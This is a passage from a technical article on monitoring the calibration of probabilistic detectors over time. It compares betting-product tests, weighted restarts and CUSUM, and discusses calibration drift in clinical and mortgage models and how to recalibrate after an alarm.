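A simulation in the same paper gives a rough idea of how often such a monitor detects overconfidence. A robot estimated its position with a motion model that ignored a steady drift, and a running product checked whether its 90% intervals were too narrow. Each of three drift strengths was tested in 20 runs of 500 steps. No run raised an alarm at half the baseline drift, three did at the baseline, and nine did at double the baseline, typically after about 143 steps. The paper treats this as the behaviour a safety case needs, but 11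 of the 20 runs with the worst drift never raised an alarm, partly because the monitor checked a random direction at each step and the drift often had little effect in that direction.

### When the detector goes wrong late

The plain product has a serious weakness: *M* shrinks while the detector is calibrated, because the sceptic keeps betting on errors that don't come often enough. After 500 of A's verdicts at 0.98, with *k* at 0.08, *M* is typically around 10⁻¹¹. If the detector then started behaving like B, *M* would have to recover from that value before it could signal the change.

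Farran solves this by starting a new product at every verdict and adding them up with weights. The product that starts at verdict *j* gets the weight 1/(j(j + 1)). These weights add up to 1, so the total still has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. It is no harder to compute than a single product: add the next weight to the running total, then multiply by the new factor. Here is how the three rules compare on verdicts at 0.98, with the steps chosen for B and an alarm level of 20:

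| Rule | False alarms if calibrated | Verdicts to alarm, B from the start | Verdicts to alarm, B after 500 calibrated verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain product | at most 5%, ever | about 43 | about 350 |
| Weighted restarts | at most 5%, ever | about 50 | at most about 190 |
| CUSUM | one per 570 verdicts on average | about 31 | about 30 |

For a detector that may go wrong at any time, the lifetime guarantee considerably delays detection. An operator who can investigate a false alarm every few months is probably better off with the CUSUM. The guarantee is more useful when an alarm triggers a drastic response, such as taking the detector out of service.

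Farran's own monitor also differs in that it looks for a change in calibration, whatever the calibration was to begin with, so a detector that has been as overconfident as B since its first day shouldn't trigger it. This suits a developer who already knows the starting error and wants alerts only about new problems. The monitor also estimates when the change happened. However, its signal fades as cases from after the change join the record it compares new ones with, so if it doesn't detect a change fairly soon, it may miss it altogether.

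### Labels that arrive together

The proof assumes that each label is known before the next verdict is due. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) points out that when outcomes arrive with a longer lag, the simple product generally loses its guarantee. Suppose a new fraud scheme produces pairs of payments that the detector judges before either label is known. Each verdict has a confidence of 0.98 and is wrong 2% of the time, but the two are always right or wrong together. With the factors 5 and 0.918, the expected product over a pair is

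$$0.02 \times 25 + 0.98 \times 0.843 = 1.33$$

The sceptic now gains on average, even though each confidence is correct on its own. *M* still shrinks in most runs, but its chance of ever reaching 20 is no longer limited to 5%.

A simple remedy is to average the factors within each batch and multiply *M* by that average. The average for the pair has an expected value of 1 no matter how its errors are linked. This restores the guarantee if each batch's labels arrive before the next batch's verdicts. However, it weakens the evidence, since two errors in a batch now multiply *M* by 5 instead of 25.

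### Calibration drift in practice

The longest record of calibration drift comes from medicine, where clinical prediction models estimate a patient's risk of an outcome such as death. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* cites EuroSCORE, a model of deaths after heart surgery, whose calibration drifted as the patients changed. The paper adds that using a model can also cause drift. If doctors treat the patients it marks as high-risk more intensively, fewer of them die, and the old link between risk factors and deaths weakens. Fraud detectors face a similar effect when fraudsters change their methods after being caught.

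Calibration can drift quickly. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* followed models that predicted the survival of COVID-19 patients in New York from the first wave on. Treatments and patients were changing constantly, and the models were less well calibrated on the next patients than on those used to build them. The researchers then checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients, repeating the check after every 500 new ones, and updated the models whenever the error passed a threshold. The updated models did better than the originals throughout.

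But drift isn't inevitable. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* plotted monthly averages on control charts for a tool that predicts blood-culture results. The AUROC and the Brier score stayed within their limits even though the share of patients admitted to hospital moved outside its limits. The study covered only about 3,000 visits, so the monthly averages were noisy and the charts could have missed a modest decline.

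Xu gives the most detailed picture, using US mortgages between 1999 and 2025. The models predicted which loans borrowers would repay early. One was retrained every January, while others stayed frozen. The retrained model's monthly AUROC varied a good deal, but about 78% of that variance in the development years, and 70% in the later test years, also appeared in simulations where the link between scores and repayment never changed. The intervals are wide, at 57% to 100% and 48% to 100%. Most of the movement in a monthly AUROC chart may therefore be unrelated to the model.

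Xu separates two kinds of drift. The level drifts when all the probabilities become too low or too high, for instance because interest rates fall and more people refinance. The slope drifts when the scores become more or less informative than the probabilities imply. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a predicted risk near 100% where the real risk is 75%. To test the slope alone, Xu takes the number of early repayments each month as given and looks only at which loans were repaid early.

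In the test years, the level alarm went off in January 2018 for both the retrained model and the one frozen in 2015. The product that tests for a slope below a fixed limit never reached 20 for either model. A more sensitive rule that looks for any change in slope signalled a decline for the frozen model in April 2018 and an improvement for the retrained model in August 2019. That rule guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months, so two signals in almost ten years are at most weak evidence of a real change.

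### After an alarm

The labels are the easiest thing to check. With the factors for B, changing one error to a right verdict divides *M* by 5/0.918, or about 5.4, and changing two divides it by about 30. Two mistaken labels can therefore cause an alarm at 20. While someone checks the labels, users can stop relying on the highest confidences. A bank could send every payment flagged at 0.95 or above to a clerk for a few weeks, which takes staff time but prevents most of the damage from confident errors.

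If the labels are correct, the correction depends on what has drifted. A change of level needs only a new offset, while a slope below 1 needs a higher temperature as well. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that resetting the offset alone did as well as or better than both refitting the offset and slope together and using a procedure that tested which kind of update was needed. Refitting the whole model on only the newest data was not clearly better than never updating, presumably because there were too few new cases.

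The choice of recalibration method matters especially for confident errors. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* proposes refitting an isotonic regression whenever the ECE over a recent window falls outside its tolerance. This is quick and needs no retraining, but Platt scaling or a cap on the confidences is safer because isotonic regression can produce infinite log scores.

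A slope near zero, like B's, means the confidences no longer separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Recalibration can't fix that, so the detector needs retraining on recent cases.

After any repair, the operator resets the product to 1 and updates it only with labels that nobody used for the repair. Each restart has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, so over ten restarts, even a detector that was calibrated throughout would have up to a 40% chance of triggering at least one.
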